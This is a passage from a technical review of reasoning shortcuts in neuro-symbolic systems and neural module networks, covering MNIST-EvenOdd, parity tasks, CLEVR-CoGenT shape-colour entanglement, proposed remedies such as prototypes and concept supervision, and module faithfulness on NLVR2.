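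More data can remove these shortcuts. Adding the example 4 + 2 = 6 leaves six readings, and adding 4 + 4 = 8 leaves only the correct one.

Marconato and colleagues tested a larger version of the problem called MNIST-EvenOdd. The network receives two handwritten digits and must predict their sum, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight of these pairs contain only even digits and eight contain only odd digits, so a network can swap the even and odd digits and still get every sum right. Three neuro-symbolic systems had $F_1$ scores between 85.1 and 99.3 out of 100 on the sums, but none scored above 0.3 on the digits themselves.

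These systems misread the digits even in the training images, so comparing their concepts with annotations would expose the problem. The same comparison would not detect the three unintended functions for `find[cube]`, because their outputs would match the annotations.

### Missing combinations and ambiguous tasks

The shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd come from the missing pairs. Other shortcuts remain even when the training data contains every combination of concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, demonstrate this with three bits and a label that gives their parity (whether their sum is even or odd). There are eight combinations of bits, four with each parity. An unrestricted network can replace each combination with any of the four that have the same parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions give the correct label every time, but only one of them leaves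 the bits unchanged.

The cause here is the task itself, because several combinations of concepts lead to the same label. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights makes the right decision in every possible traffic scene, so collecting more scenes would not help. But if an ambulance reuses the same concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it might not stop for a pedestrian in the road.

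Module networks can have either problem. The uncertainty about red cubes comes from missing combinations, and suitable images would resolve it. But if the only question is "Is there a cube or a cylinder?", `find[cube]` and `find[cylinder]` could swap roles without changing the answer for any image, and telling them apart would require a different question.

Whether complete data is enough to prevent shortcuts also depends on the network. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all 100 pairs of digits and kept 30 runs per system that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 82.9% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut when the network could mix information from the two images, but none had when it had to predict each digit separately. The same restriction reduced shortcuts from 100% to 0% on the parity task. If one network reads all three bits in the same way, it can't swap 0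 and 1 without getting the label wrong, because flipping three bits also flips the parity.

When the data can't distinguish between several concept assignments, the system should ideally remain uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) calls such a group of assignments a confusion set and describes the ideal system as spreading its probability evenly over that set. For `find[cube]`, this would mean a value of about 0.5 on a red cube.

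Many systems can't do this because they predict each concept independently. Suppose the label is 10 and there is no evidence for whether the images show (2, 8) or (8, 2). If the system gives 2 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each in both images, it also gives (2, 2) and (8, 8) a probability of 0.25 each. The correct sum then gets a probability of only 0.5. Giving (2, 8) a probability of 1 raises this to 1, so training favors a single reading even without evidence for it.

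### When the later steps are learned too

In all of these examples the reasoning step is fixed, so the system can add from the start. A module network has to learn `filter` and `count` along with `find`, which gives it more ways to reach the right answer with the wrong steps.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied systems that learn both the concepts and the reasoning. For predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd, with a small range of digits, they counted 64 shortcuts when the reasoning step was fixed and about 100,000 when it was learned.

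Some of the additional freedom is harmless. If the system swaps two concepts and the reasoning step swaps them back, Bortolotti and colleagues still consider the result to have the intended meaning. By this standard, an inverted mask from `find[dogs]` would be acceptable if `filter` undid the inversion, even though the mask is not faithful.

Other solutions fail on new combinations. In a biased version of the task, the training pairs were (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even), and the held-out pairs were (even, odd). A system can map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct result for all the training pairs, but gives −1 instead of 1 for the held-out pairs.

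Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether additional supervision prevents such failures. They could label the digits, train the reasoning step directly on the true digits, or do both. The table gives the $F_1$ scores on the final label, where 1 is perfect:

| Supervision in addition to the final label | Familiar pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning step | 0.99 | 0.01 |
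| Digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Digits and reasoning step | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling every digit teaches the system to read digits, but this was not enough, because the reasoning step never receives an even digit followed by an odd one during training. The data therefore doesn't determine what the step should do with such a pair. Even with both kinds of supervision, the reasoning step scored only 0.69 on the held-out pairs when it received the true digits directly.

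Supervising only the first modules in a program is risky. If two concepts are strongly correlated, a later module can use either one, no matter how accurately the earlier modules predict both. For example, even if `find` produces perfect masks, a later module that should use shape could still use colour.

The problem also appeared with images like those used to test module networks. On a variant of CLEVR with two to four objects per image, systems had to sort scenes into three classes defined by a logical formula. One system, which learned its own reasoning step, scored 0.99 on the classes, 0.19 on the concepts and 0.01 on the reasoning. Another system, which was given the correct formula, scored only 0.25 on the concepts. But on a digit-addition task that provably has no shortcuts, the first system scored at least 0.98 on all three measures.

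### Proposed remedies

The argument from reuse suggests training the same concepts on more tasks as one remedy. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on a few pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product, or both. One system, DeepProbLog, computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the concept assignments that lead to it. It scored 0.0 out of 100 at recognizing the digits when it learned only sums and 37.6 when it learned only products. When it learned both, it scored 99.8, and the other two systems also scored above 98.

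This is good evidence that reuse can work. A wrong reading of the digits that gives the right sum often gives the wrong product, so the second task rules it out. Adding a task would not help `find[cube]` in the example above. All four functions produce identical masks on the training images, so no additional task on those images can rule any of them out.

Another approach is to require the system to reconstruct the input from its concepts. This prevents it from merging different inputs into one concept, but it doesn't stop the concepts from swapping meanings. In the parity task, Marconato, Teso and Passerini calculated that perfect reconstruction reduces the number of solutions from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. Labelling the bits for all eight combinations would leave only one solution. With reconstruction, six labelled combinations would be enough, three for each parity, because only one assignment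 would remain for the fourth.

Labelling every combination quickly becomes expensive, so it matters which labels are most useful. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem as a puzzle. Four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with the following rules:

$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3$$

Eight assignments satisfy both rules. Learning that $n_0 = 0$ leaves two of them, and learning that $n_1 = 1$ leaves one. In general, if there are $r$ possible values and $k$ shortcuts, the number of labels needed is at least

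$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

Here one needs at least $\lceil \log_4 8 \rceil = 2$ labels, even if they are well chosen. In the worst case, every symbol on which the assignments disagree needs a label.

Takemura and colleagues also provide an algorithm that checks for shortcuts before training and adds labels until none remain. They prove that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A more basic limitation for module networks is that the algorithm needs explicit rules, which learned modules such as `filter` and `count` don't have.

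Labels can also conflict with the main task. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score on driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those relevant to turning left.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes how pretrained vision-language models could supply concept labels more cheaply, though Bortolotti and colleagues caution that such labels can be unreliable. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Takemura and Inoue instead change how the network connects to the rules. They tie each network output to exactly one logical statement and report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks than with methods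 that pass on soft probabilities.

### Prototypes

The most promising recent methods need only a few labelled images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label one image for each concept, such as one handwritten 3, and use it to build a prototype. The network $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the prototype $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the labelled examples of concept $c$. A new image $x$ belongs to concept $c$ with probability

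$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2\right)}$$

The closer an image's embedding is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Each training step therefore depends on both the rules and the image's resemblance to the labelled examples. With an ordinary classifier, an unlabelled image affects training only through the rules.

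Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives $F_1$ scores on the digits for DeepProbLog, semantic loss (which penalizes predictions that violate the rules), and logic tensor networks (which turn the rules into degrees of truth between 0 and 1). The entropy penalty encourages a system to use all the concepts equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
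|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three of these | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Pretraining started from the same number of labelled images as the prototype method and added over 150 altered copies, yet it did much worse. The extra labels therefore don't fully explain why prototypes help on this task.

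The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On Kand-Logic, a dataset of coloured shapes arranged in patterns, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining reached 0.91. The score with prototypes fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none. On the driving scenes, 126 labelled images and prototypes raised the score from 0.08 to 0.16, which is still very low.

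Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, made the method easier to apply to new tasks. They store a list of concept assignments that satisfy the rules, use prototypes to score the ones that fit each label, and train the network towards the high-scoring ones. After training the network on MNIST-EvenOdd, they tested it on held-out pairs with one even and one odd digit. Over ten runs, it identified 96.4% of the digits and 93.0% of the sums. With a similar search that didn't use prototypes, the network identified 27.3% of the digits.

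They also reran the combination of prototypes and semantic loss, which identified 85.4% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points across runs. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the variation to runs that still learned shortcuts. One labelled image per concept therefore makes shortcuts less likely but doesn't reliably prevent them.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to correlated attributes. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the bias is in which digits appear together, and a labelled 3 has the same shape whatever digit is next to it. In the `find[cube]` example, the bias is a correlation between the shape and colour of a single object. Cropping the image can separate a cube from the cylinder beside it, but not the cube's shape from its colour. If the labelled cube is blue, its embedding may represent both properties, and a red cube's embedding may be closer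 to the cylinder prototype than to the cube prototype.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts, but their proof assumes that images of the same concept are closest to the same prototype. This assumption may not hold for a red cube if the model was trained on blue cubes. Labelling a red cube and a blue cylinder would address this directly, but it requires knowing which combinations are missing from the training data and finding examples.

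## Shape modules that depend on colour

Mascharka and colleagues trained their network on CLEVR-CoGenT, looked at what its modules selected in images with swapped colours, and found a real counterpart to the `find[cube]` module that uses colour.

### The two conditions

*CLEVR* (2016), the paper that introduced the CLEVR dataset, also introduced CLEVR-CoGenT (short for Compositional Generalization Test). It has two sets of images:

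| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | Gray, blue, brown, yellow | Red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | Red, green, purple, cyan | Gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | All eight colours | All eight colours |

Researchers normally train a network on Condition A and test it on new images from both conditions. Every shape and every colour appears in training, so a network that recognized the two attributes independently would score about the same on A and B.

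### What the modules selected

Mascharka and colleagues' network answered 98.8% of questions correctly on A but only 75.4% on B. To find out why, they compared how well it identified shapes and colours. Its score for shapes fell from 0.90 on A to 0.22 on B, as described earlier, while its score for colours fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

In an example from the paper, the `Attention[cube]` module selected a gray cube and a blue cube, missed a cyan cube, and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The training images contained no cyan cubes or brown cylinders. In the same image, `Attention[brown]` correctly selected both a brown sphere and the brown cylinder, although the only brown objects in the training images were cubes and spheres.

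Mascharka and colleagues concluded that the network had entangled shape with colour, but not colour with shape. The second claim is slightly too strong, since colour identification also fell, by 0.07, although shape identification fell much more.

### Cubes called cylinders

D'Amario and colleagues tested two other module networks on Condition B, both with ground-truth programs, and broke down the results by type of question:

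| Question | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Name a shape | 37% | 40% |
| Compare two shapes | 91% | 89% |
| Name a colour | 58% | 60% |
| Compare two colours | 76% | 74% |
| Name a size | 84% | 85% |
| Compare two sizes | 75% | 75% |
| Name a material | 84% | 85% |
| Compare two materials | 74% | 74% |

In the first two rows, the networks could rarely name a shape but could usually tell whether two shapes were the same. Consistently swapping two shapes' names would explain both results. Suppose a network calls every cube a cylinder and every cylinder a cube, as it would if it relied on Condition A's colours, but still recognizes spheres. It would name the right shape about a third of the time, if the questions ask about each shape equally often. It would still compare shapes correctly, because it would give two cubes the same name, even though that name is wrong. Random guessing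 would also get about a third of the naming questions right, but only about half of the comparisons.

Vector-NMN scored higher on naming shapes (52%) and lower on comparing them (79%) when it had separate image encoders for groups of related sub-tasks. One would expect both changes if the network now swapped some objects but not others.

Faulty shape modules could explain the low scores for naming colours, even if every colour module worked. To answer "What colour is the cube?", a network first has to find the cube. If it selects a cylinder instead, its answer will be wrong, because cubes and cylinders never share a colour in Condition B. The same mistake would lower the scores for size less, because there are only two sizes and the cylinder will often have the right one.

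This may also be why comparing sizes was harder than comparing shapes. To answer a question such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", the network has to find objects by their shape. When the question is whether two objects have the same shape, it has to identify them some other way, so it avoids the faulty step.

### Why shape and not colour?

The number of functions that fit the data can't explain the difference. Training omits the same eight combinations of shape and colour for every module, so as many functions fit the data for `find[brown]` as for `find[cube]`.

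However, the two attributes are not equally good substitutes for each other. Suppose that all three shapes are equally common and that each shape's permitted colours are equally common too. In Condition A, the probability that a gray object is a cube is then

$$P(\text{cube} \mid \text{gray}) = \frac{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{8}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

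The calculation is the same for the other colours, so a network given only colour could predict the shape correctly two thirds of the time. A network given only shape could predict the colour correctly a quarter of the time for cubes and cylinders and an eighth of the time for spheres, or about 21% overall.

Once `find[cube]` can rule out spheres, it can use colour alone to separate cubes from cylinders. `find[brown]` can't rely on shape alone, because a cube may also be gray, blue or yellow, so it has to detect brown. It could also learn to reject brown cylinders, but this extra check on shape wouldn't improve its answers in training.

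The way the dataset is built gives one explanation for this dependence on colour. Another possibility is that neural networks learn colour more easily than shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on data where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and tested them on images where these cues disagreed. All three architectures relied mainly on colour, and two of them ignored the other cues almost completely. The preference held across ten random initializations.

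*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that this is because a network can recognize a colour, but not a shape, from a single pixel. It is still a conjecture that the same preference caused the entanglement in module networks. The classifiers in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment learned directly from small images, while Mascharka and colleagues' modules received features from a pretrained network.

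*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) provides much better evidence that the colour information itself caused the errors. Its system first labels the shape, colour, size and material of every object, then answers the question by running fixed functions on the labels. After training on Condition A, it scored 99.8% on A and 63.9% on B, because it had learned to classify shapes by colour. Training a separate shape classifier on gray-scale images raised the score on B to 98.4% without using any images from B. The original training images therefore contained enough information to learn shape properly, but the original classifier used colour when it was available.

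However, biased training data can also affect how well a network recognises colour. *CLEVR* originally reported that a network without modules scored 85% on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. Its score on questions about their material fell only from 90% to 81%. If choosing the wrong object gives the right material about half the time, this 9-point drop suggests that the network chose the wrong object for about 18% of the questions. That is probably not enough to explain the 34-point drop for colour, so the network may have learned which colours to expect on each shape.

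However, *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) gives an example of a network that located gray on a cylinder, although it was trained on no images of gray cylinders. The asymmetry that Mascharka and colleagues measured may therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

### Does fine-tuning repair the module?

Mascharka and colleagues next fine-tuned their network (continued its training) on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from Condition B. The table compares its answer accuracy with that of an earlier network with generic modules and that of the system in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*:

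| Network | Fine-tuned on | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mascharka and colleagues | Nothing | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| The same | B | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Generic modules | Nothing | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| The same | B | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| *Neural-Symbolic VQA* | Nothing | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| The same | B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| The same | A and B | 99.6% | 99.0% |

Condition B is as biased as Condition A, but with the colours reversed. A module that relies on colour can therefore fit the new images by reversing its rule, without learning anything about shape. The shape classifier in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* seems to have done this. After fine-tuning on B alone, the system scored almost exactly as badly on A as it had on B before. Fine-tuning it on 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B fixed the problem, because cubes and cylinders now appeared in all eight colours.

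The network of Mascharka and colleagues kept most of its accuracy on A, and they wrote that fine-tuning "rectifies the entanglement". Their measurements of the network's ability to identify shape and colour only partly support this:

| | Shape, A | Shape, B | Colour, A | Colour, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

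The gap between the network's shape scores in the two conditions shrank from 0.68 to 0.04. Learning to recognize shape regardless of colour should have brought both scores close to 0.90, while reversing its rule should have lowered the score on A to about 0.22. The result is much closer to the first outcome, but the network also became noticeably worse at identifying shapes it had previously handled well.

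This result has at least two possible explanations. The network may have learned to use shape, but less reliably, because it had only 3,000 images to learn from. Or it may still use colour for some combinations, so that it recognizes almost all red cubes but misses many blue ones. The averages are compatible with both. A score for each combination of shape and colour would help to distinguish them, as would longer fine-tuning on B. If the score on A kept falling with more fine-tuning, the module would be moving towards the reversed rule.

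Answer accuracy hardly reflects the decline in shape identification. On A, shape identification fell by 0.13, while answer accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. One reason, which *CLEVR* discusses, is that a network can often answer a question without solving every step. For example, if all the large objects in an image are metal, it can answer "What is the large cube made of?" without being able to tell cubes from cylinders.

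### Vision or reasoning?

Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, argue that the problem with CLEVR-CoGenT lies mostly in vision rather than reasoning. Their modules, called XNMs, work on a scene graph instead of a grid of image features. Each node represents an object, and each edge represents a relation between two objects, such as "left of".

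The modules were trained on Condition A with two kinds of scene graph. In the first, every node carried the object's true colour, shape, size and material as labels. With these labels and ground-truth programs, the network scored 100% on both A and B. In the second, the nodes carried visual features of detected objects, which mix the attributes. On the test images, with programs predicted from the questions, this network scored 98.1% on A and 72.6% on B. In the paper's failure examples, an object's colour determined whether the network recognized it as a cube or a cylinder.

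The perfect score shows that the later steps, such as counting and comparing, work on new combinations when they receive correct labels. It is weaker evidence about `find[cube]`, because the design leaves that module almost no opportunity to go wrong. With true labels, the module gives object $i$ the value

$$a_i = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} b_c, \qquad b = \text{softmax}(D q)$$

Here $q$ is a vector for the word "cube", $D$ contains a learned vector for every label, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of labels on the object. The softmax gives each label a weight $b_c$, and the weights add up to 1. A gray metal cube, for instance, gets the weights for "gray", "metal" and "cube" plus the weight for its size.

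Suppose the module has to give cubes a value of 1 and everything else 0. Spheres occur in every colour, size and material, so putting weight on any of those labels would give some spheres a value above 0. Weight on "sphere" or "cylinder" would cause similar errors, so all the weight must go on "cube". The module therefore can't learn the colour rule and still fit the training data, however strongly colour and shape are correlated.

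Replacing the labels with visual features makes the input less reliable, but it also makes the module's task harder. The module must now recognize a cube rather than just match the word "cube" to a label. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Shi and colleagues detected objects using the trained attention modules from Mascharka and colleagues' network. For every possible combination of attributes, such as a large red metal cube, they ran the module for each attribute and looked for places where all the masks overlapped. Their vision system therefore included modules like `Attention[cube]`, which count as reasoning steps in Mascharka and colleagues' network, so the line between vision and reasoning is blurred here too.

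*Neural-Symbolic VQA* provides cleaner evidence that the vision system alone can cause the failure. The model's reasoning functions are fixed, so they can't learn a bias, but its accuracy still fell to 63.9% on B. Accuracy reached 99.7% when the researchers trained the vision system on ordinary CLEVR images instead.

### Where the sub-task begins

Whether `find[cube]` performs its sub-task depends on its intended input. If the input is correct labels, the module only has to look up a word, which the XNM module does perfectly. If the input is image features, the module has to recognize cubes, and the modules trained on Condition A fail to do so. Most module networks use image features, so a failure of vision in these networks is a failure at the module's sub-task.

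The fault may lie in the module's own weights or in the image encoder that supplies its input. In the network of Mascharka and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-101 turns the image into features, which a small trainable encoder shared by all the modules then processes further. The ResNet-101 features must contain enough information about shape, because the same design reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary CLEVR. The entanglement must therefore arise in the shared encoder, the modules, or both.

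Some experiments suggest that the image features contribute to this dependence on colour. *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022) compared module networks built from transformers with ordinary transformers that used the same visual features. On Condition B, the two module networks scored 80.1% and 80.6%, while the ordinary transformers scored 78.9% without programs and 81.7% with them. Dividing the network into modules made little difference. Using features from an object detector pretrained on real photographs raised all four scores by 6 to 9 points.

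*FiLM* (2017) suggests that the way a network uses its features matters too. FiLM has no separate modules. It uses the question to compute numbers that scale and shift the image features, much as the embedding in a Find module scales them. After training on Condition A, it was biased against the possibility of cyan cubes. The researchers replaced the numbers for "How many cyan cubes are there?" with a combination of the numbers for three other questions:

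$$\text{cyan cubes} \approx \text{cyan spheres} + \text{brown cubes} - \text{brown spheres}$$

With these numbers, the network could count cyan cubes correctly without any change to its weights. The method applied to about a third of the questions in Condition B and raised accuracy on those questions from 71.5% to 80.7%. The network had therefore not been using some of the useful information in the image features about the new combinations. Since FiLM is not a module network, this is only indirect evidence about `find[cube]`, but it suggests that a better image encoder may not be enough.

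### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses CLEVR-CoGenT, but mostly to compare answer accuracy. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer with two extra objectives. The first penalizes the network if its representation of one concept changes when the other concepts change. The second alters some concepts during training and requires the answer to change to match. After training on Condition A, the network scored 99.2% on A and 88.2% on B, the highest score on B in the paper's comparison.

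Without either objective, the same network scored 84.3% on B. Adding only the first raised the score to 85.2%, and adding only the second raised it to 87.1%. Du and colleagues also checked the representations directly and found that the first objective made most of the concepts they sampled less sensitive to changes in the others. But they did not measure shape and colour separately, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 11-point gap comes from confusing the two.

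*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested image classifiers on held-out combinations in CLEVR. A ResNet-101 trained from scratch scored 100% on familiar combinations and 70% on held-out ones, while a pretrained version scored 36% on the held-out ones. Both held-out scores varied so much between runs that the difference may not be meaningful, but they are still a reason not to assume that pretraining always helps.

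*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained vision-language model, represents images of single objects. It compared the model's internal representations with two idealized patterns, one in which colour and shape contribute separately and one in which every combination has its own unrelated representation. The correlation was 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second, so the model represented colour and shape largely separately. However, the experiment did not control which combinations the model had seen in training, so it doesn't show what the model would have learned from data like Condition A. The 2018 measurements by Mascharka and colleagues are still the most direct evidence of how this bias affects individual modules.

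## Modules that take over one another's work

The shape modules in CLEVR-CoGenT used the wrong attribute for their own step. A module can also do part of another module's step, as when `find[dogs]` selects only black dogs and leaves `filter[black]` with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues studied this problem in an image network and a text network, changing the modules' design and training to see what made it more likely.

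### The two networks

The image network works on NLVR2. It receives two photographs and a sentence, and must decide whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The network counts all the dogs, counts the black ones, and compares the two numbers. In one example with two dogs, only one of them black, it correctly answered "false" even though `find[dogs]` had missed a dog. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the miss to `find` having taken over the filtering. But if `find` had returned only the black dog and every other step had worked as intended, the two counts would have matched and the answer would have been "true". If their explanation is right, at least one other step must have compensated for the miss.

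Before any module runs, a pretrained transformer called LXMERT encodes the sentence together with 36 proposed boxes per image, so the encoding of each word or box can depend on all the others. At most five types of module, including `find`, `filter` and `count`, have their own weights. The rest, such as `equal`, are fixed formulas, so only LXMERT and the modules with weights can take over another module's work.

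The text network answers DROP questions about passages such as football reports. Another pretrained transformer, BERT, encodes the question and the passage together. Most of the modules come from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019). For a question about the length of the longest touchdown, the program is

`find-num(find-max-num(find[touchdown]))`

Once `find` has selected the touchdowns, `find-max-num` should keep the one with the largest number, and `find-num` should return that number.

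The image network used ground-truth programs in both training and testing. These programs specified the steps, their order and the words for each step, so an unfaithful output on the 536 annotated examples can't come from misreading the sentence. The text network had to learn to write its own programs, with example programs for at most 4,000 training questions, but it ran ground-truth programs on the 215 annotated questions.

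### A counter that does the finding

`find` and `filter` learn only from the feedback passed back through `count`, so the design of `count` affects what they learn. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs. In the equations below, $p_i$ is the probability that the earlier modules give to box $i$, and $v_i$ is the list of visual features for that box.

Layer-count is the most flexible design, and resembles the `count` module of Hu and colleagues (2017):

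$$\hat{c} = \text{FF}_1\Big(\text{LayerNorm}\big(\text{FF}_2(\textstyle\sum_i p_i v_i)\big)\Big)$$

$\text{FF}_1$ and $\text{FF}_2$ are small neural networks, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. Because Layer-count receives visual features, it can learn to recognize the objects itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but Layer-count still returned the correct count of three.

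Sum-count has no weights and simply adds up the probabilities:

$$\hat{c} = \sum_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{c}}{\partial p_i} = 1$$

Sum-count adds up the probabilities of all boxes with equal weight, so it can't correct a mistake by `find` or `filter`. To get a count of three, those modules have to produce probabilities that add up to three. But Sum-count also adds up noise and duplicates. Twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each give a count of 1, and two boxes around the same dog with a probability of 1 each give a count of 2.

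Graph-count avoids most of this double counting with a method that Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018) introduced in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*. It uses the probabilities and positions of the boxes, but no visual features, and has fewer than 300 learned parameters. The method treats each box as a point in a graph and connects every point to itself and to every other point. If there are $n$ separate objects, the graph has $n^2$ connections, so the count is the square root of the number of connections.

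If two boxes cover one dog exactly and a third covers another dog, sum-count returns 3. Graph-count removes the connections between the two duplicates, along with each box's connection to itself. This leaves four connections between the first dog's boxes and the second dog's box. Since the first dog has two boxes, each connection counts as half, for a total of 2. The method then adds back one self-connection per dog, which brings the total to 4, and takes the square root to get 2. Learned functions handle boxes that overlap only partly and probabilities between 0 and 1.

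The table shows the results on NLVR2, including those for two further changes to the Graph-count network. "Isolated words" means that a module's word vectors contain no information from the rest of the sentence, and "pretraining" means that `find` and `filter` first trained on labelled boxes from another dataset. The last three columns give faithfulness as $F_1$.

| Network | Accuracy | All scored modules | `find` | `filter` |
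|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Best possible with the proposed boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

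Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The faithfulness score covers only modules that select boxes, not `count`. Changing `count` therefore changed what the other modules learned.

The network with Layer-count had the highest accuracy of the module networks and by far the lowest faithfulness. With the boxes from all the examples pooled, only 6.9% of those its modules selected were correct, compared with 34% for the network with both further changes. Subramanian and colleagues also averaged the overall scores in other ways, and each time the network with Layer-count came last and the one with both further changes came first.

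Sum-count and Graph-count had the same overall faithfulness, but Sum-count had higher precision (0.49 against 0.37) and lower recall (0.31 against 0.39). The way they treat duplicate boxes may explain part of this difference. If two boxes cover one dog, Sum-count gives the right total when each has a probability of 0.5, but neither box then passes the selection threshold, so the dog counts as missed.

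### Words that carry their context

For the phrase "red car", the program is `filter[red](find[car])`, and `find` should receive only the word "car". But LXMERT has already encoded "car" in the context of the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" may also contain the information that the car is red. `find[car]` can then learn to select only red cars.

Berlot-Attwell gives a similar example for spatial relations. In "red objects left of the cube", a module that should find everything left of the cube could learn to return only the red objects there.

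This kind of leakage weakens the argument from reuse even when the data is balanced, because `find[car]` can select red cars for one question and blue cars for another.

Before LXMERT encoded the sentence for a module, Subramanian and colleagues removed the words that the module was not supposed to use. In one example, the original `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the image, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and no llama was eating. With the other words removed, it selected the llamas correctly.

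Across all the examples, isolating the words raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 but lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. The higher recall is consistent with `find` no longer leaving out objects that a later step should remove. But the modules also selected more wrong boxes, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Hiding the rest of the sentence prevents `find[car]` from using the word "red", but it doesn't train the module to recognize cars.

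In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) tested how mixing information between words affects accuracy on new kinds of question. Their network splits a question into phrases and works out which objects each phrase refers to, starting with single words. It normally processes each phrase without access to the rest of the question. When they added a transformer layer that mixed information between the words first, accuracy on CLEVR hardly changed, from 99.1% to 98.9%. Average accuracy on CLOSURE, which rearranges the steps of CLEVR questions, fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.1 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

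### Training on labelled boxes

Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` with direct feedback on their outputs. They used questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs in which annotators had marked the objects with boxes. A proposed box counted as correct if its IoU (intersection over union) with a marked box was above 0.75, and incorrect if it was below 0.25. They trained the modules on both these labels and the answers, then trained the whole network on NLVR2 using only the answers.

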